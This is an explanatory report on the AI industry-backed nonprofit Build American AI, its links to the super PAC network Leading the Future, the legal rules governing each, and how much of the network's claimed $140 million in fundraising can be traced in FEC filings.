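# Build American AI: its nonprofit structure, its ties to the super PAC Leading the Future, and who paid for its influencer campaign

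## What are Build American AI and Leading the Future?

Build American AI is a US advocacy nonprofit that campaigns for policies the AI industry favors. It is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's project tracking the industry's political money, lists the network's core backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. The nonprofit and the super PACs both want Congress to adopt a single national framework for AI that would override state laws.

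Leading the Future spends on candidates, while Build American AI tries to sway public opinion through television and online ads, sign-up drives and, according to a May 2026 report in Wired magazine, payments to social media influencers. US law puts the two groups in different categories, so the public can learn much more about Leading the Future's money than about Build American AI's.

### What a super PAC may do

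An ordinary political action committee (PAC) may accept at most $5,000 a year from any one person and may give a candidate at most $5,000 per election. A super PAC may accept unlimited contributions but may not give money to candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) defines a super PAC as a committee that makes only independent expenditures.

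The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, defines an independent expenditure in *Understanding independent expenditures* as money that someone spends, independently of every candidate, campaign and party, on a message that openly urges people to elect or defeat a particular candidate. The message does not have to mention the donors' interests. American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 on an ad for congressional candidate Chris Gober before the March 2026 primary in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad promoted Gober as a "Trump conservative" and did not explicitly mention AI. Its closest reference to AI was a line about technology investment in Texas to "defeat China".

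Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations and unions could pay for independent expenditures out of their own funds. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court then struck down caps on donations to groups that make only independent expenditures. It reasoned that if this spending does not corrupt candidates, the government has no anticorruption interest in capping the donations that fund it. Foreign nationals and federal contractors still may not give to a super PAC, and every super PAC must register with the FEC and file public reports that identify its donors.

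### What a 501(c)(4) may do

Build American AI is a "social welfare" organization, tax-exempt under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. The IRS requires such a group to operate "exclusively" for social welfare but reads that word to mean "primarily". Lobbying for laws related to the group's purpose counts as social welfare and may be its main activity. Working for or against candidates does not count, but the group may do some as long as it is not the main activity. Regulators almost never enforce the limit on election work, according to *What Is Dark Money?*, an explainer from Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that advocates fuller disclosure.

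The nonprofit mainly uses issue advertising, which means paid messages about a policy that do not expressly urge a vote for or against anyone. Federal law does not define the term, as the Institute for Free Speech's *Rules for Political Advertising on Television and Radio* (2014) notes. An issue ad may name a politician, as in "Call Senator Smith and ask her to support a national AI standard." An ad that says "Vote against Senator Smith" is express advocacy, and whoever pays for it must report the spending to the FEC. Sponsors must also report spending on broadcast, cable or satellite ads that refer to a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. Neither rule covers an influencer's post that praises American AI and mentions no candidate.

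Critics call the money behind such groups dark money, meaning political spending whose original donors are hidden from the public. Federal campaign finance law does not use the phrase. USAFacts' *Dark money definition* applies it to groups that report certain election spending but not its sources, so "anyone can look up the ad and the price" but not the donors. Issue ads can be harder to trace because the FEC usually receives no report of them either. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, which broke the news of Build American AI in October 2025, described it as a dark money organization.

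### Why run both

The founders of Leading the Future announced its launch in a press release, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). They promised an "ecosystem" of super PACs and 501(c)(4)s that would have "maximum flexibility" in the 2026 elections and afterward. The super PACs would support and oppose candidates, while the 501(c)(4)s would develop policy, publish scorecards on legislators, organize supporters and run rapid-response campaigns against what the founders called misinformation.

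The cryptocurrency industry had tried a similar arrangement two years earlier. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily on the 2024 elections, and one of Fairshake's strategists, Josh Vlasto, went on to co-lead Leading the Future (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). Fairshake worked alongside Stand With Crypto, a 501(c)(4) created by the crypto exchange Coinbase, which graded candidates and recruited members of the public to write to Congress. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, an investigation of Build American AI's supporter list, argues that Stand With Crypto mainly helped the industry's image, by letting it point to ordinary people who wanted light regulation instead of a few very rich donors.

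Donor privacy is another advantage, though the press release does not mention it. The public cannot see who gives directly to Build American AI, and Transformer could not establish whether any AI executive or company had done so. Transformer did find in FEC data that Leading the Future had sent money to Build American AI by the end of 2025. That money is easier to trace because the super PAC discloses its own donors. The known transfers run opposite to the textbook case, in which a donor gives to a nonprofit, the nonprofit gives to a super PAC, and the super PAC's report lists only the nonprofit. Citation Needed argues that layering money through several committees and a nonprofit obscures its original source, which is clearly right about direct gifts but only partly right about money that starts in the super PAC.

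### From the launch to the midterms

Leading the Future went public in late August 2025. Its press release claimed more than $100 million "already committed", which means donors had promised the money, but some may not yet have paid. Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, led the network with Zac Moffatt, who runs a Republican consulting firm. The network set up one arm for each party. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on AI safety.

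Build American AI followed in late October. A person familiar with its plans told Axios that it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. In November it began a $10 million campaign for what its executive director, Nathan Leamer, called "a uniform national approach to AI", according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. By early March 2026 it had also spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads asking people to sign up, and it presented the 500,000 or more who did as grassroots advocates. Transformer could work out the cost of these ads only because Google and Meta publish data on the political ads they carry.

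Wired reported on the influencers in May 2026. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, a second-hand account of Wired's report, describes a campaign to promote American AI and present China's progress as a danger to US jobs, data privacy and national security.

The super PACs' largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, which wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* that Bores lost, but that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

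After that, the AI super PACs pulled back. A few days before the general election, Sledge (2026) used FEC records to calculate in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how far the public had turned against AI. Meanwhile, Build American AI was expanding. At the end of August, it announced a campaign in favor of data centers, the large computing sites that AI depends on, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the group had about $50 million in cash on hand and was also starting its own super PAC, Building the Future.

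The midterms on November 3 went badly for the network. Democrats won control of Congress, and in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) counted voter anger over data centers among the forces that shaped key races. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

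Leading the Future finished the election cycle with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan. That is less than half of what Build American AI held in August. The figures are from different dates, and the nonprofit has presumably spent some of its money since, but it clearly held a large part of the operation's resources, and it does not have to name its donors. On November 16, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced a separate set of influencer campaigns, in which one post was labeled as an ad and mentioned Build American AI.

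### One national rulebook

Congress can override state laws by passing a national law on the same subject, which lawyers call federal preemption. Without it, AI companies must follow the rules of each state where they do business. California has passed several laws on AI development, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025.

Moffatt and Vlasto argued at the launch that their opponents wanted to slow the deployment of AI and "erect a patchwork of regulation", and that this would hurt American workers. President Trump has made the same case, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". The argument has merit because a developer usually releases the same model to the whole country, and fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one.

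Transformer reported that Build American AI and its affiliates had supported efforts to overturn state AI laws but had never presented concrete details of the national standard they wanted. Congress could preempt state laws and replace them with strict federal rules, weak ones, or none. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a version of the last option, a ten-year moratorium on new state AI regulation with no federal safety standard in its place, as part of a large budget bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both been supportive of it. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill after opposition from both parties.

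Transformer found that Build American AI's website mentioned regulation only once outside the privacy policy, in a template letter urging legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations." Someone who saw only the group's ads, however, could easily have thought it championed regulation. In one ad, the group declared that "Congress must act now", and in another it asked viewers to support Trump's call for a national standard.

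The founders had assigned "proactive policy development" to their 501(c)(4)s, so the lack of detail falls short of their own plan, even though an advocacy group has no obligation to draft a bill and Congress would rewrite the draft anyway. In August 2026 Build American AI held up Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models for building data centers, but those models don't cover what a federal law should require of AI developers.

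People judge a call to eliminate state AI laws differently when it comes from the companies and investors those laws would bind, but viewers of a paid post can't do this unless they know who paid for it. Who funded the influencer campaign, and what does Build American AI's nonprofit structure hide about that funding?

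## Who runs Build American AI, and how closely is it tied to Leading the Future?

Build American AI does not name its donors, but reporters have identified several people who run it. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, was a vice president at Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, and its legal president, Jill Barclay, was a managing director there. Zac Moffatt, who co-founded Targeted Victory, runs Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto, and both spoke for Build American AI when it launched. The two organizations clearly work together, but reporters have not established whether Leading the Future legally controls Build American AI or approves its spending.

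### The network

Leading the Future is at the center of the network and mostly passes money to two other super PACs that buy the ads, Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. It had raised more than $75 million by the end of March 2026 but had reported no independent expenditures of its own as of early June, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Think Big and American Mission each got $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February 2026. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that each got a further $10 million in the second quarter.

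Think Big had raised about $25 million by mid-October, $24.5 million of it from Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Nearly all the rest was a single gift from the investor Ronald Conway.

| Organization | Legal form | What it does | Reported money from Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Federal super PAC | Raises money and passes it on | – |
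| Think Big | Federal super PAC | Buys ads in Democratic races | $24.5 million by mid-October 2026 |
| American Mission | Federal super PAC | Buys ads in Republican races | At least $20 million by the end of June 2026 |
| American Mission Florida | Florida political committee | Bought ads for a candidate for governor | $3 million in March 2026 |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Runs issue ads, sign-up drives and influencer campaigns | $500,000 by the end of 2025 |
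| Building the Future | Federal super PAC, announced by Build American AI | Supports candidates who favor data centers | None by the end of September 2026 |

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the network's independent expenditures at $37.6 million across 50 races. Half of the money supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. The remaining 22 percent paid for attacks on Democrats, almost all of it against Alex Bores. The network spent nothing attacking Republicans.

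The Texas Tribune noted that AI-linked super PACs use generic names that hide their connection to the industry. Its examples, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, belong to the rival network, Public First. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes American Mission and Think Big as part of "a network of affiliated entities" and accuses both of using shell companies to hide how they spend their money.

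Leading the Future said in February 2026 that it would spend $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, become governor of Florida. American Mission Florida, the network's committee in the state, registered that month and gave a Staples store in Tallahassee as its main address. The committee's chair was Bill Furst, Sarasota County's property appraiser. WUSF's *Sarasota’s property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026) found no close ties to the AI industry in Furst's ethics disclosures and could not work out why he was involved. Furst did not respond to WUSF's calls or messages.

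Leading the Future gave the committee $3 million on March 4, which was still its only funding when WUSF reported on it in April. The committee spent about $2 million on ads for Donalds. For example, broadcasting records cited in Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026) show that it paid a Tampa station about $63,000 for 15-second spots and a similar amount for 30-second ones. Ads from the network's Republican super PAC avoided mentioning AI and instead promoted President Trump's endorsement of Donalds, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026).

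Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told WUSF that committees often pass money among themselves to obscure its source, which he called in some ways "a form of political money laundering." Anyone can trace the Florida committee's money to Leading the Future, and from there to Andreessen Horowitz's founders and the Brockmans, though few viewers of a 15-second ad will do so. The public can't trace donations made directly to Build American AI in this way.

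### The crypto model

The network's design comes from the cryptocurrency industry. Moore (2025) drew the comparison in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* when Leading the Future launched. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) likewise describes AI donors as "closely tracking" what crypto donors had done.

The crypto super PAC Fairshake built up a very large fund before the 2024 elections. As Sledge describes, it then used the money to punish candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked and to help allies and possible allies in both parties. Such a fund is valuable partly as a deterrent, because a legislator who has seen a colleague lose an expensive race may decide that regulating the industry isn't worth it. Leading the Future copied the two-party structure, and its campaign against Bores was its main attempt at punishment.

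Build American AI is more closely tied to Leading the Future than Stand With Crypto was to the super PAC Fairshake. Leading the Future's founders announced in advance that they would operate through 501(c)(4)s as well as super PACs, and its leaders then introduced Build American AI to the press. Stand With Crypto, Fairshake's issue-advocacy counterpart, graded candidates, set up local chapters, and made at least four visits to the Capitol to argue for policies that Fairshake's donors also wanted. Coinbase created Stand With Crypto and was one of Fairshake's largest donors. According to Transformer, Fairshake and Stand With Crypto had no formal connection but often worked in alignment.

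Some of the same people worked on both the crypto and AI industries' campaigns. Vlasto is a spokesperson for Fairshake. Logan Dobson, a vice president at Targeted Victory, ran Stand With Crypto. Chris Lehane, whom many people credit with designing the crypto strategy, is now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. His career shows that someone at OpenAI understands that strategy very well, but it isn't evidence that he or OpenAI directs Build American AI.

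The model suits AI less well than it suited crypto. Transformer argues that there was never a significant group of "crypto voters". Presumably there were few committed anti-crypto voters either, so Fairshake could spend heavily without provoking much of the public. Many more people have strong views on AI. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. By October 2026, Leading the Future had gone a full quarter without reporting a new donation, and *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described it as "in dire straits".

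### Who speaks for Build American AI

The best evidence that the two groups share leaders comes from the leaders' own statements. When Build American AI launched in October 2025, Moffatt and Vlasto, whom Axios identified as the co-heads of Leading the Future, described the new group's plans to Axios by saying "we will expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups." Axios quoted nobody else from the new group. In early 2026, after the nonprofit said it had signed up 500,000 supporters, Leading the Future's leaders told Punchbowl News that the number was close to a million. They would be unlikely to announce the nonprofit's plans or update its figures if they had no role in running it.

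Press accounts also blur the distinction between the two groups. Newsio (2025), in what appears to be a repost of a CNBC report, attributed the $10 million campaign of November 2025 to Leading the Future and quoted Leamer as head of "the PAC's advocacy arm". Transformer has used almost the same phrase. The label adds only a little evidence, since reporters may have taken it from the group's press material or from each other. Ecarma (2026), in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*, wrote that the nonprofit is run jointly by a Republican operative and one from Democratic circles. The description fits Moffatt and Vlasto, but Ecarma does not name them or explain what authority they have.

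Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesperson, told Axios in July 2026 that the super PAC's resources would help it build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", just after it had sent $20 million to Think Big and American Mission. In August, Insurance Journal quoted Hunt, again speaking for Leading the Future, praising Donalds, for whom American Mission Florida had bought ads. These statements connect Leading the Future to the committees that buy election ads, but they don't show who speaks for Build American AI.

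Build American AI's launch of the super PAC Building the Future is stronger evidence of its ties to Leading the Future. The nonprofit announced the super PAC in August 2026 as its own project, but Hashim and Irwin described it as Leading the Future's, and Citation Needed and Transformer's tracker list it as part of the Leading the Future network. Building the Future later supported Darline Graham in South Carolina alongside American Mission.

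### Leamer, Barclay and Targeted Victory

Targeted Victory connects the leaders of both organizations. Moffatt founded the firm in 2009. According to Leading the Future's launch release, as Georgia CEO reproduced it, the firm has raised more than $2 billion online for its clients and worked for over half of the Republican leadership in Congress. Moffatt later took a senior post at Stagwell, the firm's parent company. Vlasto came from the Democratic side, as a former chief of staff to New York governor Andrew Cuomo and a partner in the consulting firm Bamberger & Vlasto.

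Leamer was Targeted Victory's vice president of public affairs. Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, reports that Leamer advised Ajit Pai, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, and sits on the board of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group that a watchdog has traced to the Koch political network. A construction trade group paid Leamer's small consulting firm more than $150,000 in 2024. Builders have an interest in data centers, but the payment came before Build American AI existed.

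Barclay is less visible but matters more to the question of legal control. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that company filings list Barclay as Build American AI's president. Barclay had also worked on the crypto campaigns, as treasurer of America Forward Now. That group funded Digital Innovation for America, which attacked politicians skeptical of cryptocurrencies and reportedly also received funding from Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer could not reach Barclay for comment.

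Another former Targeted Victory executive, Josh Arnold, joined Andreessen Horowitz in 2025 and is registered to lobby on AI for the firm. Targeted Victory alumni now work for the super PAC, the nonprofit and one of the network's main donors. These ties make informal coordination easy, but they don't show who is in charge. Washington's consulting world is small, and former colleagues often end up on related projects without one of them controlling the others.

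### The Digital First Project

Leamer was previously executive director of the Digital First Project, a similar nonprofit with undisclosed donors and close ties to Targeted Victory. It campaigned for "market-friendly policies" on technology, and congressional committees and the White House quoted Leamer as its director. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* found that the Digital First Project did not exist as a legal entity. Leamer explained that it was "a project within American Resolve", a 501(c)(4) that Stephen DeMaura set up in 2022. DeMaura and Leamer were both vice presidents at Targeted Victory at the time.

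American Resolve's tax filings show where most of its money went:

| Year | Donations | Total spending | Paid to Targeted Victory | Share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $505,000 | $266,405 | $200,405 | 75% |
| 2023 | $547,000 | $399,473 | $344,038 | 86% |

In 2022 it reported no payroll costs. It spent $157,500 in 2024 but did not break that figure down. Tad Rupp, a partner at Targeted Victory, now runs American Resolve, and Barclay is its secretary.

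Transformer concluded that American Resolve appears to be a channel for funding Targeted Victory. That may be right, but Targeted Victory may have kept only a small part of the money. American Resolve described the 2022 payments as "media consulting placement" and the 2023 ones as "media and field services", and agencies that place ads usually pass much of the money on to the broadcasters and websites that carry them. The more serious problem is that Targeted Victory's own executives set up the nonprofit and still run it, so it is not clear that anyone independent could have asked whether another supplier would have been cheaper or better.

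The donors' interests are also unclear. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that Meta had hired Targeted Victory to turn the public against its competitor TikTok. Early the next year, the Digital First Project ran ads warning that TikTok spied on Americans. Transformer did not show that Meta paid for these ads, and outsiders cannot check without a list of donors. Viewers had a similar problem three years later with Build American AI's influencers, who also warned about Chinese technology.

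American Resolve also gave $20,000 to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance in 2022, while Leamer was on that group's board and DeMaura was one of its officers. Leamer did not comment on the grant and referred Transformer to the two organizations. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance said it did not comment on grants, and DeMaura, Rupp and Targeted Victory did not respond.

Leamer responded to the investigation by saying that Open Philanthropy, the Center for Effective Altruism and the Tarbell Center had funded or employed Transformer's staff, and accused them of "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". These ties matter because Transformer is the source for much of what the public knows about Build American AI, and its backers may well influence which groups it investigates. But its figures for American Resolve come from public tax filings, and Leamer's statement did not dispute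 them. Leamer did not name the donors to the Digital First Project, American Resolve and Build American AI when Transformer asked.

### Who controls the nonprofit

None of this establishes who legally controls Build American AI. A nonprofit corporation has no owners, and its board normally has the final say, including over the president and executive director. Transformer's reporting identifies Barclay as president and Leamer as executive director, but it does not identify the board members, who appoints them, or who must approve large payments. It also does not establish whether Moffatt or Vlasto holds a formal position at the nonprofit.

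The press statements and overlapping résumés fit several arrangements. Moffatt and Vlasto could run both organizations, with Leamer carrying out their decisions. They could be paid consultants to the nonprofit, with contractual influence but no vote. Or Leamer and the board could make their own decisions and coordinate with the super PAC because they want the same things. The first seems the most likely because only Moffatt and Vlasto spoke at the launch, but that evidence is circumstantial.

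It isn't improper in itself for a super PAC and a nonprofit to work this closely together. The ban on coordinating with candidates, campaigns and parties doesn't stop them from sharing leaders, staff or plans. Control matters because it determines who is responsible for the influencer campaign. If Leading the Future's leaders approve the nonprofit's budget, they are also responsible. If they don't, responsibility lies with Leamer, Barclay and a board whose members are not publicly known.

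### What Build American AI has done

The $10 million campaign of November 2025 was the nonprofit's first large project. According to the Newsio report, a memo about the campaign promised television, digital and social media ads, along with 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in a single week. The ads and calls were aimed at Congress, which would have to pass a national AI standard. President Trump had already endorsed one in a post a few days before the campaign, and Leamer had reportedly been at the White House shortly before that post. In December, Build American AI applauded an executive order that called for a federal framework to override state laws.

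Build American AI has also sent candidates a questionnaire on AI policy. Transformer suggested that the group might be preparing to grade them, as Stand With Crypto did. That would fit the plan in the founders' launch release, which gave the 501(c)(4)s the job of producing scorecards.

The group next built a list of supporters. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* reported that the group had signed up more than 500,000 people and wanted a million "activists" by Memorial Day. The group said its supporters were calling congressional offices, signing petitions and writing to Congress, but not donating. It credited online petitions and "digital outreach" for the list, but did not say how much of that outreach was paid advertising.

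Transformer reported that the sign-up ads cost $500,000 to $600,000 and had received between 10 million and 12 million views by the start of March 2026. The ads asked people to give their contact details to help the US "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home." If every supporter signed up through the ads, each one cost about a dollar.

Transformer accepted that many of the supporters appear to be real people, and most advocacy groups advertise for members, so a cost of a dollar per name doesn't prove that the supporters are fake. But filling in a form is a very small commitment, and there's little evidence that many of these people would do more. The number of sign-ups mostly reflects how much the group spent on ads. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First's nonprofit, called the list "vaporware". Carson works for the other side, but Build American AI could easily answer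 him by publishing how many supporters have called or written to Congress.

The data center campaign, announced on August 31, 2026, has more money available than any of Build American AI's other projects so far. The group told Axios it would pay for ads, research, press outreach, public education and grassroots work in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, and would expand as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027. Moore found that the industry had a direct stake in all three states. OpenAI was planning a huge data center in central Ohio and a $15 billion one in Port Washington, Wisconsin, while candidates for governor in Kansas were debating a possible moratorium on construction.

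Trump wrote the same day that communities should want data centers unless they wanted to be "backwards and poor". Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) contrasted his comment with the industry's "far more disciplined campaign" to persuade skeptics. In its milder announcement, the nonprofit promised that data centers would "benefit communities first" and praised Texas for making companies pay for the infrastructure they use.

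Its ads and posts were less careful. Some of the ads Ecarma collected were flag-waving appeals about winning the AI race, while others promised "a more inclusive economy" beside stock photos of young Black professionals. In one post the group insisted that data center construction jobs "are not temporary". Research that Ecarma cites found that most of the direct jobs are temporary construction work, and that even large sites usually need fewer than 200 permanent staff. Builders may well find work at the next site, but that doesn't help the town they leave. Build American AI also claimed that "China-aligned networks" had helped stall $23.6 billion of AI projects in 14 states. Ecarma traced this claim to a report that blamed protests by a fringe left-wing group in California, and called the report dubious.

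It's hard to tell how much of the campaign reached voters before the midterms. Ecarma wrote that the group was spending "tens of millions of dollars", but the only figure of that size the article gives for Build American AI is the $50 million it had in the bank. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported that candidates and outside groups had spent $173 million on general election ads about data centers, almost all of them negative. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million on such ads and Republicans spent nothing. The ad-tracking firm AdImpact found no commercials that made an overtly positive case for data centers.

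That finding is surprising because Build American AI had announced its campaign two months earlier. The ads Ecarma found were on Facebook, and AdImpact may have classified the group's other ads as about AI in general. The group may also have saved most of its money for the 2027 legislative sessions. Its case for data centers got very little visibility compared with the ads against them.

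## Who has funded Leading the Future, and how much of the reported $140 million can be traced?

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, have given Leading the Future $25 million each. Greg and Anna Brockman have given $12.5 million each. Together, these gifts make up about 99 percent of what named outside donors have given the network's federal super PACs. In April 2026 the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but only about $76 million appears in reports to the FEC. The other $64 million or so is probably a mix of gifts to the network's nonprofits and pledges that donors had not yet paid.

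### The donors on record

For five months after the launch, the network's own statements were the public's only source on who was funding it. On January 30, Leading the Future (2026) filed its year-end report, which covers August 15 to December 31, 2025. The table lists the outside donors that Citation Needed, Transformer and the news site NOTUS (2026) identified from FEC data.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date | Share of total |
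| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $25 million | Half on August 22, 2025, half on February 11, 2026 | 33% |
| Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | Half on August 22, 2025, half on February 11, 2026 | 33% |
| Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 | 16.5% |
| Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 | 16.5% |
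| Ronald Conway | Think Big | $500,000 | October 21, 2025 | 0.7% |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 | By the end of 2025 | 0.3% |
| Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 | By the end of 2025 | 0.1% |

These gifts add up to $75.85 million. Leading the Future has also reported about $440,000 that didn't come from anyone in the table, which could be bank interest or smaller donations.

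No large donor seems to have joined the list since February 2026. Citation Needed's tracker, which includes spending from the last weeks before the midterms, shows no later gift among the network's top donations. After the election, Stan still put Andreessen's and Horowitz's gifts at $25 million each. The super PAC's bank balance also fits this. According to Axios, it fell from $51.1 million at the end of March to $31.5 million at the end of June, about as much as the $20 million the super PAC transferred to its affiliates in those three months. A large new donation would have kept the balance higher unless the super PAC had spent it right away.

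Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told the New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026), which summarizes the Times' reporting. The money didn't arrive in that quarter or the next.

In June, Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time" and apologized for the distraction the super PAC had caused them. Some employees had criticized the first donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Brockman had also said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. The change became public only when the Times obtained the message and reported on it at the end of September. The couple had promised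 $25 million by a set date but did not pay it, so any fundraising total that included the pledge was too high by that amount.

The $100 million the network advertised at its launch was also mostly promises. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) reported the figure on August 25. Andreessen and Horowitz had made their first gifts, totaling $25 million, three days earlier, and the Brockmans' money came more than two weeks later. The network's federal super PACs have still not reported $100 million from outside donors.

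### The network's own totals

At the end of January 2026, Leading the Future said that it, its affiliated super PACs and its nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and ended the year with $70 million in cash. NOTUS published these figures alongside the much lower ones in the new FEC reports. In April, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million to date, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

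The $140 million is therefore the total the network says it has raised since it began. It doesn't show how much the network planned to spend on influencers or anything else. Leading the Future itself had only about $51 million on hand when the figure came out.

A check of the totals against FEC reports should count only money from outside the network, because affiliates report transfers from Leading the Future as money received. By the end of March 2026, Leading the Future had taken in $75.5 million, Think Big $10.5 million, American Mission $10.25 million and American Mission Florida $3 million. These receipts add up to about $99 million, but that total counts $23 million twice. By mid-October, after more transfers, the same addition would have given more than $120 million, even with no new large donors.

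Citation Needed's tracker makes the same mistake on a smaller scale. Its "combined" figure of $80.8 million includes the $5 million that Think Big received from Leading the Future in December 2025. Without that transfer, the total is just under $76 million.

The next table compares the network's claims with the money that outside donors gave to its federal super PACs.

| | End of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
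| --- | --- | --- |
| Total claimed by the network | $125 million | More than $140 million |
| Received by Leading the Future | $50.3 million | $75.5 million |
| Outside gifts to Think Big | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Outside gifts to American Mission | $0.25 million | $0.25 million |
| Total in FEC reports | About $51 million | About $76 million |
| Gap | About $74 million | About $64 million |
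| Share of the claim that is traceable | 41% | 54% |

The FEC figures for spring run to March 31 and the network made its announcement in mid-April, but the gap shouldn't matter much because no large gift appeared in the following quarter. For the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives $50.8 million, while NOTUS gives $50.3 million. The difference equals Conway's gift to Think Big, which Bloomberg Government probably included.

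Campaign Legal Center says AI companies and wealthy individuals had given more than $180 million ahead of the midterms. That figure includes money from Anthropic, which supports the rival network, so it can't be used to check Leading the Future's total.

### What could explain the gap

**Unpaid commitments.** The gap between the network's claimed total and the total in FEC reports shrank by about $10 million from December to April. It shouldn't have shrunk if the whole December gap was money that nonprofits had already received, because both totals are cumulative and those gifts would still be missing from FEC reports in April. The claimed total also rose by only about $15 million over a period in which Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million. The simplest explanation is that the $125 million claimed in December already included at least part of their February gift, which they had promised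 but not yet paid. The network may instead have understated its April total, since $150 million is also "more than $140 million", but political groups rarely understate their fundraising.

The cash figures support the same conclusion. If the network had raised $125 million and still had $70 million, it must have spent $55 million in a little over four months. Its federal super PACs had spent less than $2 million of the money they got from outside donors, so its nonprofits and any other affiliates would have had to spend more than $50 million. Reporters have found only one large project from those months, Build American AI's $10 million campaign, which started in November.

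So the $125 million almost certainly included commitments. It's less clear whether the $140 million did, because neither the network's statement nor Axios' report explains how the network calculated it. In mid-April the Brockmans' second $25 million was two weeks late, but Brockman had not yet told OpenAI's staff that it wasn't coming, so the network could easily have counted it.

**Gifts to nonprofits.** Some of the missing money did exist. The network claimed $70 million in cash at the end of 2025, and Bloomberg Government found $49.6 million in its federal filings. If the claim was accurate, organizations that don't report to the FEC held the other $20 million or so. These were most likely Build American AI, which had about $50 million by the following August, and any other nonprofits in the network.

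Very little of that $20 million can have come from Leading the Future. The super PAC raised $50.3 million in 2025, gave $10 million to Think Big and American Mission, and ended the year with $39.3 million. That leaves about $1 million for all other spending, including its own running costs. NOTUS wrote that the super PAC gave "$5 million each" to its two affiliates "and the advocacy arm Build American AI", which could be read to mean that the nonprofit also got $5 million, but the amounts in the filing rule out a payment that large.

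The Florida state committee's only known funding by April was the $3 million from Leading the Future, which is already in the FEC total. Donors may have given directly to committees in other states. Those committees would normally have to name their donors in state filings, but no one has reported finding any such donations.

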